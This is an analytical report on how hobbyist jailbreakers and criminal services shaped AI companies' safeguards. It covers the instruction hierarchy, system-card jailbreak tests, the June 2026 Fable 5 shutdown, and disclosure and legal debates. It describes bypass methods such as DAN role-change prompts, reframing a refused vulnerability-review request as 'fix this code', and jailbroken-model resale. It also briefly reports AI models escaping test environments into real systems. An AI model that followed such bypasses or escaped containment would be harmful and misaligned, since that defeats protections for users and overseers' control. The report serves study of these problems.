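In the abstract of the system card included in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI acknowledged that the model's safeguards prevent some misuse but "remain brittle in some cases". Reddit users had been demonstrating this weakness in ChatGPT for more than three months. But OpenAI could equally have learned of it from the 50 or more experts it consulted before releasing GPT-4. The abstract mentions outside experts but not the forums.

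Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, came closer to acknowledging the hobbyists. Metz reported in April 2023 that Brockman had retweeted one of Alex Albert's posts about jailbreaks and written that the company was considering a bounty programme or a network of red-teamers. OpenAI set up its Red Teaming Network later that year.

This order of events fits the idea that jailbreakers influenced OpenAI, but the company had already used outside testers for GPT-4, so the network may only have made an existing practice more regular. Brockman also called "democratized red teaming" one reason OpenAI released its models. If so, the company wanted the public to look for faults, which is roughly what jailbreakers were doing.

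Albert's move from Jailbreak Chat to Anthropic shows that a company hired from the jailbreaking community, but not that Anthropic would otherwise have spent less on safeguards. Someone who is good at getting forbidden answers out of a model is probably also good at getting useful ones, and a company that sells a chatbot needs both skills. A corporate red-teamer told Inie and colleagues that the team had started copying Twitter users. That is better evidence of a change in methods, though it comes from only one anonymous person.

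### The instruction hierarchy

Prompt injections and many jailbreaks exploit a model's tendency to give text from a user or a stranger's web page as much authority as its developer's instructions. In April 2024 OpenAI researchers proposed a defence in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024). They compared the weakness to a computer running every program with full access to the machine.

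"The Instruction Hierarchy" ranked the text that a model receives. The system message, or system prompt, has the highest priority, followed by the user's messages, the model's own output, and the results of tools such as web searches.

The researchers trained the model to follow lower-ranked instructions that fit the higher-ranked ones and to disregard those that conflict with them, because a model that ignored everything except the system message would be useless. For example, a car-sales chatbot should speak Spanish if a user asks it to.

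Researchers taught a model to follow compatible instructions by splitting requests, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts and placing them at different levels of authority. They then trained the model to give the answer it would have given to the whole request. When instructions conflicted, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked ones. For example, if the developer asks for a translation and the text contains an order, the model should translate the order rather than obey it. They also trained another model to hide instructions in search results, rewarding it when those instructions confused the first model.

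When the model can't simply carry on, it should refuse. The paper's example is a user who tells the model that it is now DAN.

The researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo this way and compared it with a version that had not seen these examples. They report that robustness improved by up to 63% on their main tests and by up to 34% on kinds of attack left out of the training, including jailbreaks. The DAN example suggests that the training did not exclude these attacks completely. Much of the test material came from hobbyists and players. The jailbreak tests used prompts from Albert's site and others known to have worked on ChatGPT, and further test attacks came from Lakera's password game, Gandalf, and a similar online game called Tensor Trust.

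The jailbreak tests are doubtful evidence for the researchers' conclusion that the model had learned the hierarchy. The researchers had put the jailbreaks in the system message, the most trusted position, so following the hierarchy would not have led the model to ignore them. The model may instead have become more likely to refuse anything that looked like an attack. That would also explain its result on one of the two tests where it did noticeably worse than the comparison model. In that test, the researchers combined Jailbreak Chat prompts with harmless requests.

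OpenAI's main reason for the work seems to have been prompt injection. The paper calls it the most concerning attack, and opens with an email assistant that a stranger's message tricks into forwarding the user's entire inbox. Any company that wanted to offer such assistants would eventually have faced this problem. OpenAI's *Deep research system card*, which covers a product that searches the web, also lists new training against malicious instructions found online. But Willison and Goodside, who had made prompt injection well known, belonged to the same small circle as the early jailbreakers, and Wallace and colleagues cite Willison's 2022 post. The two may well have led OpenAI to do the work sooner.

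OpenAI later taught the hierarchy to its o1 model, partly because businesses building on o1 could add their own message to every prompt and might use it to get around OpenAI's restrictions. In o1's system card, OpenAI (2024) reports how often the model gave priority to the right message:

| Test | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| System message conflicts with user | 68% | 78% |
| System message conflicts with developer | 74% | 80% |
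| Maths tutor keeps the answer from a user who tries to trick it | 33% | 95% |
| Model withholds a forbidden phrase that a developer's message tries to elicit | 82% | 70% |

The model resisted some tricks much better than before, but it still got about a fifth of the plain conflicts between instructions wrong. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) credits the 2024 paper with the first training-based defence of this kind. It adds that no published method had trained a model on more than four levels, or penalised serious violations more heavily than trivial ones.

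### Jailbreak tests in system cards

The o1 system card also contains the best evidence that users' jailbreaks affected a company's testing. It lists four jailbreak tests:

- jailbreaks that OpenAI had identified in real ChatGPT conversations
- publicly known jailbreaks, applied to OpenAI's standard set of forbidden requests
- jailbreaks from human red-teamers
- StrongREJECT, scored on the most effective tenth of the techniques for each request.

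OpenAI could collect jailbreaks from ChatGPT without anyone's cooperation, so someone who pasted in a prompt from Reddit could have supplied test material without knowing it. The card doesn't give the origins of these jailbreaks, and they may include many that people improvised without ever visiting a forum. The link to the forums is easier to trace in StrongREJECT, whose published set of attacks includes four prompts from Jailbreak Chat.

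A separate test for forbidden content used some of the most toxic conversations in WildChat, a public collection of a million ChatGPT conversations. GPT-4o gave acceptable answers 94.5% of the time, and o1 did so 98% of the time.

OpenAI reports that o1 resisted jailbreaks much better than GPT-4o, and attributes this to the model's ability to reason about safety rules before answering. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, objected that the company had tested a different version from the one it released. OpenAI does warn in the system card that results for the released model may vary slightly. Mowshowitz's criticism of the scores is fair, but it doesn't affect the evidence about where the tests came from.

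In 2025 OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card* listed only the red-teamers' jailbreaks and StrongREJECT. It no longer included jailbreaks from ChatGPT, which had been the list's most direct connection with ordinary users, though the company may have continued to test its models on them without publishing the results.

Anthropic said in June 2026 that its testing of Claude Fable 5 had found no universal jailbreaks, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*. This headline result was a claim about what attackers could discover, not a score on old prompts. Amateurs can still contribute to such testing through contests like Gray Swan's, but only on targets that the sponsors and organisers choose.

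### Staff and release dates

Anthropic has published more than most companies about reassigning staff. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in the month before the model's launch on 9 June, the company doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards against cyberattacks by moving people from various teams. The company didn't give a headcount, so the increase could be ten people or a hundred.

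Its stated reason was the ability of the underlying model. Fable 5 is a more heavily protected version of Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* gives the same explanation for the strict filters. When its writer asked Fable 5 "What is protein?", the question triggered a switch to a weaker model.

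Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company's classifiers had to withstand attempts to bypass them, which required further research and testing. Anthropic began with a very broad biology filter because waiting for a more precise one would have delayed general access by weeks or months. The prospect of jailbreaks therefore affected ordinary users before anyone could attack the released model.

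On 12 June the US government restricted access to the model after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed its safeguards. By the end of the month Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked their technique more than 99% of the time and was creating a team to monitor reports of jailbreaks around the clock. This is the clearest case of a company changing its safeguards because of a particular jailbreak, but corporate researchers found it, and the government had intervened before Anthropic announced the fix. The closest example involving hobbyists is OpenAI's November 2023 update to ChatGPT, which stopped many well-known forum prompts from working.

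In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disclosed that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amodei's statement that Anthropic had earlier held Mythos back for four months.

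Some coverage confused the release pause with a separate delay of at least six weeks in training the next model. The training delay was mainly to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Neither purpose has much to do with jailbreaks. OpenAI took a similar step with its next flagship model, according to *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026).

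Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. The company did not publish a breakdown, so outsiders can't tell how many of these staff will work on jailbreaks.

### Other explanations

AI companies had their own reasons to expect misuse. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he began working on the risks of AI in 2016, six years before ChatGPT. His earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), lists cyberattacks, bioterrorism and loss of control among those risks. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that after Mythos, he predicted biological risks might soon follow. A company that expected these risks would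 have built safeguards even if nobody had posted jailbreaks on Reddit.

A company can predict that a model will have dangerous abilities without knowing whether refusal training can contain them. Hobbyists provided some of the earliest and most visible evidence that it couldn't. Companies would probably have learned this from academic research anyway, since the GCG attack appeared in July 2023 and owed little to the forums. The hobbyists' main effect may therefore have been that companies learned it a few months earlier.

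Government pressure best explains the changes of June 2026. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* confirms that the restriction came within days of Fable 5's release. When the government lifted it, Anthropic promised early access to models and safeguards, staff to support government testers, and dedicated teams for joint research. These commitments require people and computing power regardless of what hobbyists do.

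Business customers need assistants that strangers can't hijack, which gives AI companies a strong reason to work on the instruction hierarchy, but they also dislike filters that interrupt legitimate work. Anthropic says, according to Forrester, that Fable 5 hands queries to a weaker model in under 5% of sessions. That could still be a serious nuisance for a company whose staff work in biology or security.

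The November 2026 measures may also have been a response to AI models escaping from internal test environments. Johnson reports that this happened during the summer with models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, and that some broke into real systems. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the training delay, but the escapes would have given any company reason to put more people on monitoring and security.

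### Grading the evidence

In the table, "documented" means a company's own account or a known hire establishes a link between the change and hobbyists. "Plausible" means the timing or circumstances fit such a link, but another explanation also fits. "Unsupported" means nothing on record links the change to hobbyists in particular.

| Change | Hobbyists supplied prompts or people | Hobbyists changed priorities |
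|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 system card, 2023 | Unsupported | Plausible |
| OpenAI's Red Teaming Network, 2023 | Plausible | Plausible |
| Albert's move to Anthropic | Documented | Unsupported |
| ChatGPT update, November 2023 | Plausible | Plausible |
| Instruction hierarchy, 2024 | Documented | Plausible |
| Jailbreak tests for o1, 2024 | Documented | Plausible |
| Extra safeguards staff before Fable 5, 2026 | Unsupported | Unsupported |
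| New Fable 5 classifier, June 2026 | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| Anthropic's release pause, November 2026 | Unsupported | Unsupported |

The strongest case in the priorities column is the November 2023 update, which seemed to target forum prompts, although OpenAI never confirmed this. The grades for 2026 cover only hobbyists, but jailbreaking in general clearly mattered to Anthropic, which cited one jailbreak when announcing its new classifier and designed its filters expecting others.

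An unsupported claim may still be true. For instance, Anthropic's engineers could have learned a lot from Pliny's posts without mentioning him in an announcement. Internal planning documents or interviews with the people who made the decisions would be much better evidence than system cards. They might also show that companies had planned some of the 2023 work before ChatGPT came out.

### Did jailbreaks distract from alignment?

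If jailbreakers did change companies' priorities, the change may not have been for the better. Safeguards against jailbreaks mostly stop people from misusing a model and do much less to stop a model from pursuing harmful aims of its own, which may be a harder problem. Because jailbreaks are easy to demonstrate and count, companies could assign too many staff to them and too few to slower research on alignment.

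Some critics think the harder problem is very far from solved. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that safeguards deal with most of the problems of today's systems, apart from their economic and social effects, but doubts that competent operation and moderate caution will be enough for superintelligence. He had made a similar point in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), writing that things look grim for everyone if the problems go well beyond what Anthropic's methods can solve. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development.

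These are reasons to put more effort into alignment, but they don't show that jailbreaks took effort away from it. That would require evidence that the people working on safeguards would otherwise have worked on alignment. In November 2026 Anthropic moved staff to both alignment and safeguards, mainly from the teams that train and run its models. The transfers before Fable 5's launch are less clear because the company didn't name the teams that lost people.

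Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also addresses the harder problem of misalignment, which it treats as its first threat and discusses for more than 60 pages. The length of a report is, however, a poor guide to how many people work on a subject. The report lists monitoring and blocking classifiers among the company's protections when its own staff use the models, so some tools for stopping jailbreakers can also help contain a misaligned model.

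The two problems can also share a cause. Wei and colleagues argue that many jailbreaks work because safety training fails to carry over to unfamiliar kinds of request. A similar failure could make a model behave badly without any attacker, so research into why it happens is useful for alignment. The objection is more convincing when a company only adds another filter, which may block the jailbreak but doesn't improve the model's training.

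## Misuse, forum bans and the rules on publishing jailbreaks

A researcher testing a filter and a criminal trying to get past it may type much the same prompt, so companies, forums and courts need some other way to tell research from misuse. They could look at the person's intent, the target, the model's output, or how the person publishes the method. Each of these criteria gives the wrong result in at least one real case.

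### Criminal services

The most thoroughly documented case is Microsoft's lawsuit against a group it calls Storm-2139. According to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), the company discovered in late July 2024 that someone was using its customers' API keys to make prohibited images. An API key is a string of characters that identifies a paying customer's software, so anyone with the key can use the service at that customer's expense.

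The group had allegedly built two programs. One gave users a simple page for requesting images from DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, and the other passed their requests to Microsoft with a stolen key attached. The first program tried to stop Microsoft's system from rewording prompts, which the system does partly for safety, and told users when the filter had rejected a prompt. That made it easier to find wording that got past the filter. Microsoft alleges that the defendants made thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities who had not consented.

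Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in Virginia in December 2024 and obtained a court order that let it seize a website the group relied on. In February 2025 it named four defendants, who appeared to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides the group into creators who wrote the tools, providers who adapted and supplied them, and users. It reports that suspected members emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame one another. These allegations come only from Microsoft, but they are unusually detailed.

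Stolen API keys are fairly easy to get. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* describes a batch of stolen data that appeared on Telegram in August 2026. The data came from 5,871 infected computers and contained thousands of working login sessions for technology and AI companies and dozens of working API keys.

Trim, the Russian-speaking hacker who built an attack tool on jailbroken Claude models, bought his key from a Telegram reseller for $4. Maor (2026) reports in *How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform* that Trim first shared his methods for free, posting a tutorial with six ways around Claude's refusals on a Russian-language crime forum on 13 March 2026. (Mascellino gives the date as 31 March, but Maor's is the original report.) Trim was new to the forum and said he wanted to earn its members' trust. On 21 June he returned to advertise AI Pentest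 Checker, which he said could scan a website for weaknesses and write a report in under ten minutes.

It is unclear how much the jailbreak added to this product. Fourteen conventional scanning tools do part of the work, and another model, GLM-5, writes the reports on how to exploit what they find. In his tutorial, Trim recommended switching models for requests that Claude kept refusing, if necessary to an uncensored one on a server rented for $3 an hour. His advice partly supports Pliny's argument about open models, but he still put Claude at the centre of his product, presumably because it was better.

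Most of what is known about the tool comes from Trim's own advertising, as relayed by a company that sells security products, and both Trim and the company had reasons to make it sound impressive. Maor also treats Trim's use of a leaked system prompt from Claude Fable 5 as a serious escalation, describing the prompt as the main mechanism telling the model what not to do. This probably overstates its importance, since Fable 5 also has refusal training and separate classifiers, which do not depend on keeping the prompt secret.

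Kriminal is a subscription chatbot service that resells jailbroken Grok, though it told users of a crime network that it was not a jailbreak around someone else's model. ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* found that code the website sends to visitors' browsers lists its suppliers, with Grok as the main model and others for specialised tasks. Kriminal adds a jailbreak prompt to every request. Subscriptions cost between $12.99 and $99 a month. SiliconANGLE's *Criminal AI tool Kriminal is mostly just Grok with a jailbreak* (2026) reported the findings on 19 August.

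Kriminal's home page claimed more than 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages. If both figures are right, the average user had sent about eight messages, which suggests that many people tried the service and left. ThreatDown argues that no single supplier can deal with Kriminal, because the host, the payment processor and the model developers each see only part of the operation. That seems right about the whole business, but Grok's developer could presumably close Kriminal's account, which would remove its main model until the operators opened another account or switched models.

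The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI* describes an earlier service, advertised in February 2025, that also appeared to be Grok with jailbreaking instructions. Sophos' *AI in the underground* reports that since January 2026, more criminals have been looking to hire or work with AI specialists, including prompt engineers.

Some of the activity is just boasting. ZeroFox's *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* records someone claiming, one day after Fable 5's release, that he had bypassed its system prompt. Such a claim is easy to make and can attract customers. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) found that criminals mostly use AI to speed up routine work, such as drafting phishing messages, and have been slower than expected to adopt fully autonomous hacking. There is a market for jailbroken models, but there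 is better evidence that people sell them than that their customers do much damage with them.

### Sexual images of real people

The harm is easier to see when people use these methods to make sexual images of someone they know or have seen online. Emanuel Maiberg of the news site 404 Media has spent a couple of years following a Telegram group that trades such methods. Pixel Envy's *The Telegram Group Jailbreaking Grok* quotes his view that sexual images of real people, including minors, are "the cost of doing business with AI image generators". The blog's writer disagrees, because companies choose how to design their products. An open text box lets people experiment until they find a weakness, while a tool that only removes objects from photographs leaves much less room to experiment.

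Some of this abuse doesn't need a jailbreak. In December 2025 Wired reported that users of Google's and OpenAI's chatbots were turning photographs of fully clothed women into realistic pictures of them in bikinis. Mwende (2025) reports in *Tech users exploit Google, OpenAI AI to create bikini deepfakes* that basic English prompts were enough in Wired's own limited tests. OpenAI told Wired that it had loosened some restrictions on adult bodies in nonsexual settings earlier that year, though it still prohibited altering someone's likeness without consent.

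Whether the user needed a jailbreak makes no difference to the woman in the photograph.

### Four ways to tell research from misuse

Intent is the most natural test, but it is hard to observe and easy to fake. One of Trim's methods was to convince Claude that he was a legitimate security auditor, and a company reading the conversation might have believed him too. People can also cause harm without meaning to, since someone who asks a forum to put a stranger in a bikini may think of it as a joke.

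Whether the target's owner gave permission is a good test of misuse for attacks on computers. Scanning a website with the owner's agreement is ordinary security work, and scanning it to break in is not, even if both people use AI Pentest Checker. Storm-2139 fails the test because its members allegedly used other people's accounts. But most hobbyists attack a chatbot through their own account without the company's agreement, so requiring permission would make DAN a case of misuse, along with much independent research. It would also clear someone who makes a sexual deepfake on their own computer, because they haven't attacked anyone else's system.

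Judging jailbreakers only by the output leads to different mistakes. In July 2026, researchers at the security company Mindgard got Grok to produce sexual and violent images with a prompt that never explicitly asked for them, according to Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026). Malwarebytes reported that the same jailbreak had worked on ChatGPT, whose pictures of dead women left one of the researchers in tears. The researchers would look like abusers by that standard, and three of the defendants in Microsoft's lawsuit would look innocent because they allegedly gained access unlawfully but made nothing that broke the company's content rules.

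How openly someone publishes does not reliably identify them as a researcher on its own, either. Trim published a free tutorial, while participants in OpenAI's biology bounty sign non-disclosure agreements. Care in publishing can still limit harm. Malwarebytes chose not to link to Mindgard's description of its technique, partly because the images were so disturbing. ThreatDown, which belongs to Malwarebytes, was less cautious and printed part of Kriminal's jailbreak prompt.

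A better question is who could be hurt, and whether they agreed to the risk. Getting a chatbot to swear hurts nobody, but undressing a real woman in a picture hurts her, however easy the prompt was and whoever owns the computer. By this standard, Mindgard's work was different because the researchers were not trying to humiliate a particular person, although one of them worried that the dead women resembled real victims in the training images.

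The question is much harder for a prompt that gets detailed advice about chemical weapons. Nobody is hurt when the chatbot answers, and the danger depends on who reads the prompt later. In those cases, how people publish the prompt matters most.

### The end of r/ChatGPTJailbreak

Reddit banned r/ChatGPTJailbreak on 18 December 2025. The community had grown far larger since 2023, when it was a specialist forum. PiunikaWeb reported that it had more than 229,000 members and that there was a complaint that Reddit had given no warning. Visitors saw a notice stating that the community had broken Rule 8.

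Under Reddit's site-wide Rule 8, users must not "break the site" or interfere with its normal use. It is an odd rule to apply to people discussing other companies' chatbots. Reddit's later clarification of the rule covered bots, unauthorised scraping and automatically created accounts, but did not mention jailbreaking.

Reddit most likely banned r/ChatGPTJailbreak over bikini deepfakes. Wired found a Reddit thread called "gemini nsfw image generation is so easy", in which someone posted a photograph of a woman in a sari and asked others to put her in a bikini. Another user supplied the altered picture. Reddit removed both posts after Wired alerted it, and a spokesperson said the company had also banned the subreddit. Mwende does not name the subreddit, but Drecksler (2025), in *Google and OpenAI chatbots strip women in photos to bikinis*, identifies r/ChatGPTJailbreak as one of the places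 where users traded these tips before the ban.

Reddit also told Wired that its rules prohibit nonconsensual intimate images. If that was the reason for the ban, it is unclear why the notice cited Rule 8 instead. PiunikaWeb mentions speculation that some prompts might have interfered with Reddit's agreements to supply data to companies such as OpenAI. RoboRhythms' *r/ChatGPTJailbreak Banned After Rule 8 Enforcement* calls the ban a deliberate message to jailbreakers, though its evidence is mostly Reddit's silence. The cause of the ban is not fully documented, and it would help to know when Wired first contacted Reddit and what Reddit's staff discussed before acting.

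Bans like this one are unusual. Spam accounted for 76.7% of the communities that Reddit banned between July and December 2025, and a lack of moderators accounted for 98.4% of the rest. Only about 0.4% were banned for any other reason. r/ChatGPTJailbreak is in that group unless Reddit counted it as spam or as unmoderated.

Within hours, members were moving to Discord servers, and some were taking their prompts to decentralised platforms, which no single company can close. That early report doesn't show where most of them settled. RoboRhythms argues that closing an open forum hides weaknesses without fixing them, and the argument has some merit. Shen and colleagues could study r/ChatGPTJailbreak because anyone could read it, whereas some Discord users were already trying to keep their prompts away from companies. But the same openness let a stranger post a woman's photograph and quickly find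 someone willing to alter it. Reddit could have removed those threads and kept the rest, although moderators would have had to check a great many posts.

### Terms of service and the law

Two days before the Reddit ban, the social network X, where people can also use Grok, announced new terms. X's *Updates to our Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) describes the extra prohibitions only as covering "interfering with the services" and makes users responsible for their prompts and for what the AI produces. But CryptoSlate's *X claims the right to share your private AI chats with everyone* quotes a clause from the full terms, which took effect on 15 January 2026, that lists jailbreaking and prompt injection among the forbidden ways of bypassing the platform's controls. X's 2024 terms had no such wording.

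PiunikaWeb thought the two decisions looked like part of a coordinated effort by the large platforms. The timing suggests a link, but X would have needed to draft its terms before Reddit acted, and nothing else connects the two decisions.

Other companies' terms can cover jailbreaking without using the word. Microsoft's customer agreement forbids customers to "work around any technical limitations" in a product. An older version of xAI's *Terms of Service* prohibits reselling the service, so a business like Kriminal would have broken those terms even without a jailbreak. Broad terms let companies tolerate most jailbreakers and act against a few, which makes it hard for jailbreakers to know what is safe.

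The usual penalty for breaking a company's terms is a closed account, and doing so is not automatically a crime. US computer-crime law mainly concerns access without permission, which is why the stolen keys are so important to Microsoft's case. A hobbyist who pays for an account and jailbreaks the chatbot is in a much stronger legal position but still faces some risk.

Microsoft also sued under section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which prohibits breaking the digital locks that control access to copyrighted works. The company's argument has three steps:

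1. Its software, including the software that filters content, is a copyrighted work.
2. API keys and filters control access to that software.
3. By using stolen keys and getting around the filters, the defendants reached parts of the software that would otherwise have been closed to them.

The argument is fairly conventional when applied to the keys, but much less so when applied to the filters. If a court accepted it for the filters alone, an ordinary jailbreak might break copyright law. Storm-2139 is a poor case for settling this, because a judge could rule against the defendants over the keys without ruling on the filters.

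A few months earlier, in October 2024, the US Copyright Office had declined to recommend a section 1201 exemption for people who get around digital locks to study bias and other harmful behaviour in AI models. Supporters of AI red teaming had asked for the exemption, but the Office reasoned that the obstacles researchers described came mainly from companies' control over their own platforms, not from section 1201. That reasoning implies that much red teaming does not need the exemption, but the decision did not help researchers whose accounts a company had closed.

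The law addresses sexual images more directly. The Take It Down Act, which the United States adopted in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including images made with AI. The Act applies whether or not the maker used a jailbreak. But it defines intimate images mainly by nudity and sexual acts, so it probably does not cover many of the bikini pictures.

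### Promises to leave researchers alone

Companies can also protect researchers by promising not to punish them. In March 2024 Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues proposed two such promises in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, and hundreds of people signed an open letter in support. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue people who test its models in good faith and follow its rules for reporting what they find. Under a technical safe harbour, it would not close their accounts for doing so.

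The second promise matters more to most jailbreakers, who are far more likely to lose an account than to face a lawsuit. It is also harder to keep, because a company's automated systems detect forbidden requests but not the reasons for them, and anyone could claim to be a researcher after being caught. Longpre and colleagues suggested that independent bodies such as universities could help decide who should have protected access, or that companies could offer a fair appeal after a suspension. Vetting would help exclude people like Trim, but it could also exclude someone like Walker, who had no institution behind him when he wrote DAN.

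Since then, companies have mostly offered protection within programmes that they control. OpenAI's biology bounties of 2025 and 2026, for example, gave only accepted applicants permission to attack particular models on particular questions. In January 2026 the bounty company HackerOne published a standard safe harbour for AI research. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith testing as authorised and not to take legal action over it. This goes further than a bounty because it can cover problems that no bounty pays for. However, it binds only the companies that adopt it, and a promise from one AI developer would not stop Reddit from banning the forum where researchers share findings.

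### Publish openly, or tell the company first?

Under responsible disclosure, a researcher tells a system's maker about a fault and gives it time to respond before telling the public. In ordinary software security, 90 days is a common limit. The maker gets a chance to protect its users, and the deadline discourages it from ignoring the report.

Wei and colleagues followed a version of this for their jailbreaks, whereas Pliny normally publishes his. The argument for publishing is that secrecy mostly keeps honest people uninformed, since criminals already teach one another, as Trim did. A public jailbreak also embarrasses a company into acting and lets users and customers check claims that a model is safe.

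The evidence for these points is mixed. OpenAI's November 2023 update suggests that companies respond to what people post. But Trim's forum does not show that every criminal already has every method, since some still pay Kriminal for a jailbroken model or advertise for prompt engineers. Publishing a prompt can still help some of them.

Telling the company first has a different problem, because jailbreaks are harder to fix than software bugs. A programmer can often remove a bug completely, but after OpenAI patched the forum prompts, rewording them made them partly effective again. Publishing a jailbreak after the fix is therefore safer than publishing it before, but not as safe as publishing a software bug that has been fixed.

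Someone who finds a jailbreak may also not know whom to tell. Mindgard's jailbreak worked on both ChatGPT and Grok, so warning OpenAI alone would have left Grok's users exposed, and a fix at one company might alert people to try the method elsewhere. To address this problem, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) calls for standard reports of AI flaws and a way to send them to every developer affected.

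The two sides disagree mainly about how many people would misuse a published prompt but would not have found one themselves, and about how much a company can fix before publication. Both probably vary with the subject. For a prompt that makes a chatbot tell rude jokes, notifying the company in advance is hardly worth the trouble. For one that elicits reliable instructions for a weapon, even a small number of new users would be too many, and a researcher could publish the model version and success rate while giving the prompt itself only to developers and government testers. Prompts that produce sexual images of real people are closer to the weapons case, because each day without a fix can produce new victims and a later patch cannot remove images already made.

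### Pliny keeps one to himself

In July 2026 Pliny, a strong advocate of openness, claimed to have a universal jailbreak technique but decided not to publish it. He withheld it because he feared "more model bans", not because he was following responsible disclosure.

Someone who wants the public to have unrestricted access to AI would defeat their own purpose by publishing a jailbreak that leads the government to withdraw a model, as with Fable 5 in June. ThreatDown quotes an industry acknowledgement that perfect resistance to jailbreaks may not currently be possible for any developer. If so, a government that withdraws models because someone has jailbroken them could find a reason to withdraw almost any of them, and jailbreakers who like using the models have a reason to keep their jailbreaks private.

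Outsiders cannot test Pliny's claim while the technique stays secret. If he meant "universal" in his usual sense of working across models, several companies may have been vulnerable at once. Keeping the technique secret would prevent people from copying it, but the developers could not fix the weakness unless he told them. Someone else could still find the same technique and sell it.

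## The Fable 5 shutdown of June 2026 and the rating of jailbreak severity

Pliny's fear of "more model bans" came from the shutdown of Claude Fable 5 a month earlier. He and Amazon researchers had separately claimed to have jailbroken the model, and the government acted on Amazon's report.

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) gives the fullest account of the first days of the shutdown, and Anthropic has published dates for the rest.

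- 9 June: Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the less protected version, to a few trusted partners. Fable 5 passes sensitive requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.
- Within days: Pliny announces that he has "liberated" Fable 5.
- 11 June: Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, tells Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the jailbreak his researchers have found.
- 12 June: The Commerce Department orders Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The letter arrives at 5:21 pm, and both models are offline by about 10 pm.
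- 26 June: The department lets a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again.
- 30 June: The department lifts the controls on both models.
- 1 July: Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide.

The order was an "is-informed letter", according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In such a letter, the government tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Under US rules, giving technology to a foreigner inside the country also counts as an export. Anthropic employed foreigners and had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it could comply only by shutting everyone out.

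### Pliny's claim

Pliny posted that he had used several AI agents together to get Fable 5 to discuss hacking, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. He included screenshots and what he presented as the model's system prompt. In SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that he had only coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, which works on nearly all language models. Anthropic said he had not got past the classifiers, which were the strongest protections. It also said that Fable 5 had not written some of the outputs, and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. Opus 4.8 may have written the outputs that Fable 5 did not, since it takes over when a request looks sensitive.

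The dispute was partly about what "jailbreak" means. The usual definitions set no threshold for harm, but Anthropic's spokesperson said the attacker had to bypass the core safeguards and get meaningful help with something like a bioweapon. Pliny may well have done what DAN's writers would have recognised as a jailbreak without making Fable 5 dangerous. Outsiders cannot determine which model wrote which responses, because Anthropic has the records. None of the accounts of the government's decision names Pliny's post as a cause.

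### "Fix this code"

Few outsiders have read the Amazon report. The best description of it comes from Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, whom Anthropic asked for an opinion. She set up Microsoft's first bug bounty and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026).

In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris explains that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused when they asked it to review the code for security issues, but complied when they then asked it to "fix this code". After several manual steps, they had scripts that tested whether the fixes worked.

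A model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so the second request produced much of the information that the first had not. Kahn (2026), in *‘Fix this code’*, points out that an attacker could use the same trick to locate weaknesses. Testing a fix can also mean attacking the flaw, which may be why Anthropic described one output as code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, while Moussouris wrote only of test scripts.

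Moussouris thought the model was working as intended. Defenders find, fix and test flaws every day, and she thought blocking the technique would make the model worse at defence. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, though she said her colleagues had not yet read the report.

Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the flaws that Fable 5 had found. Every model Anthropic tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit.

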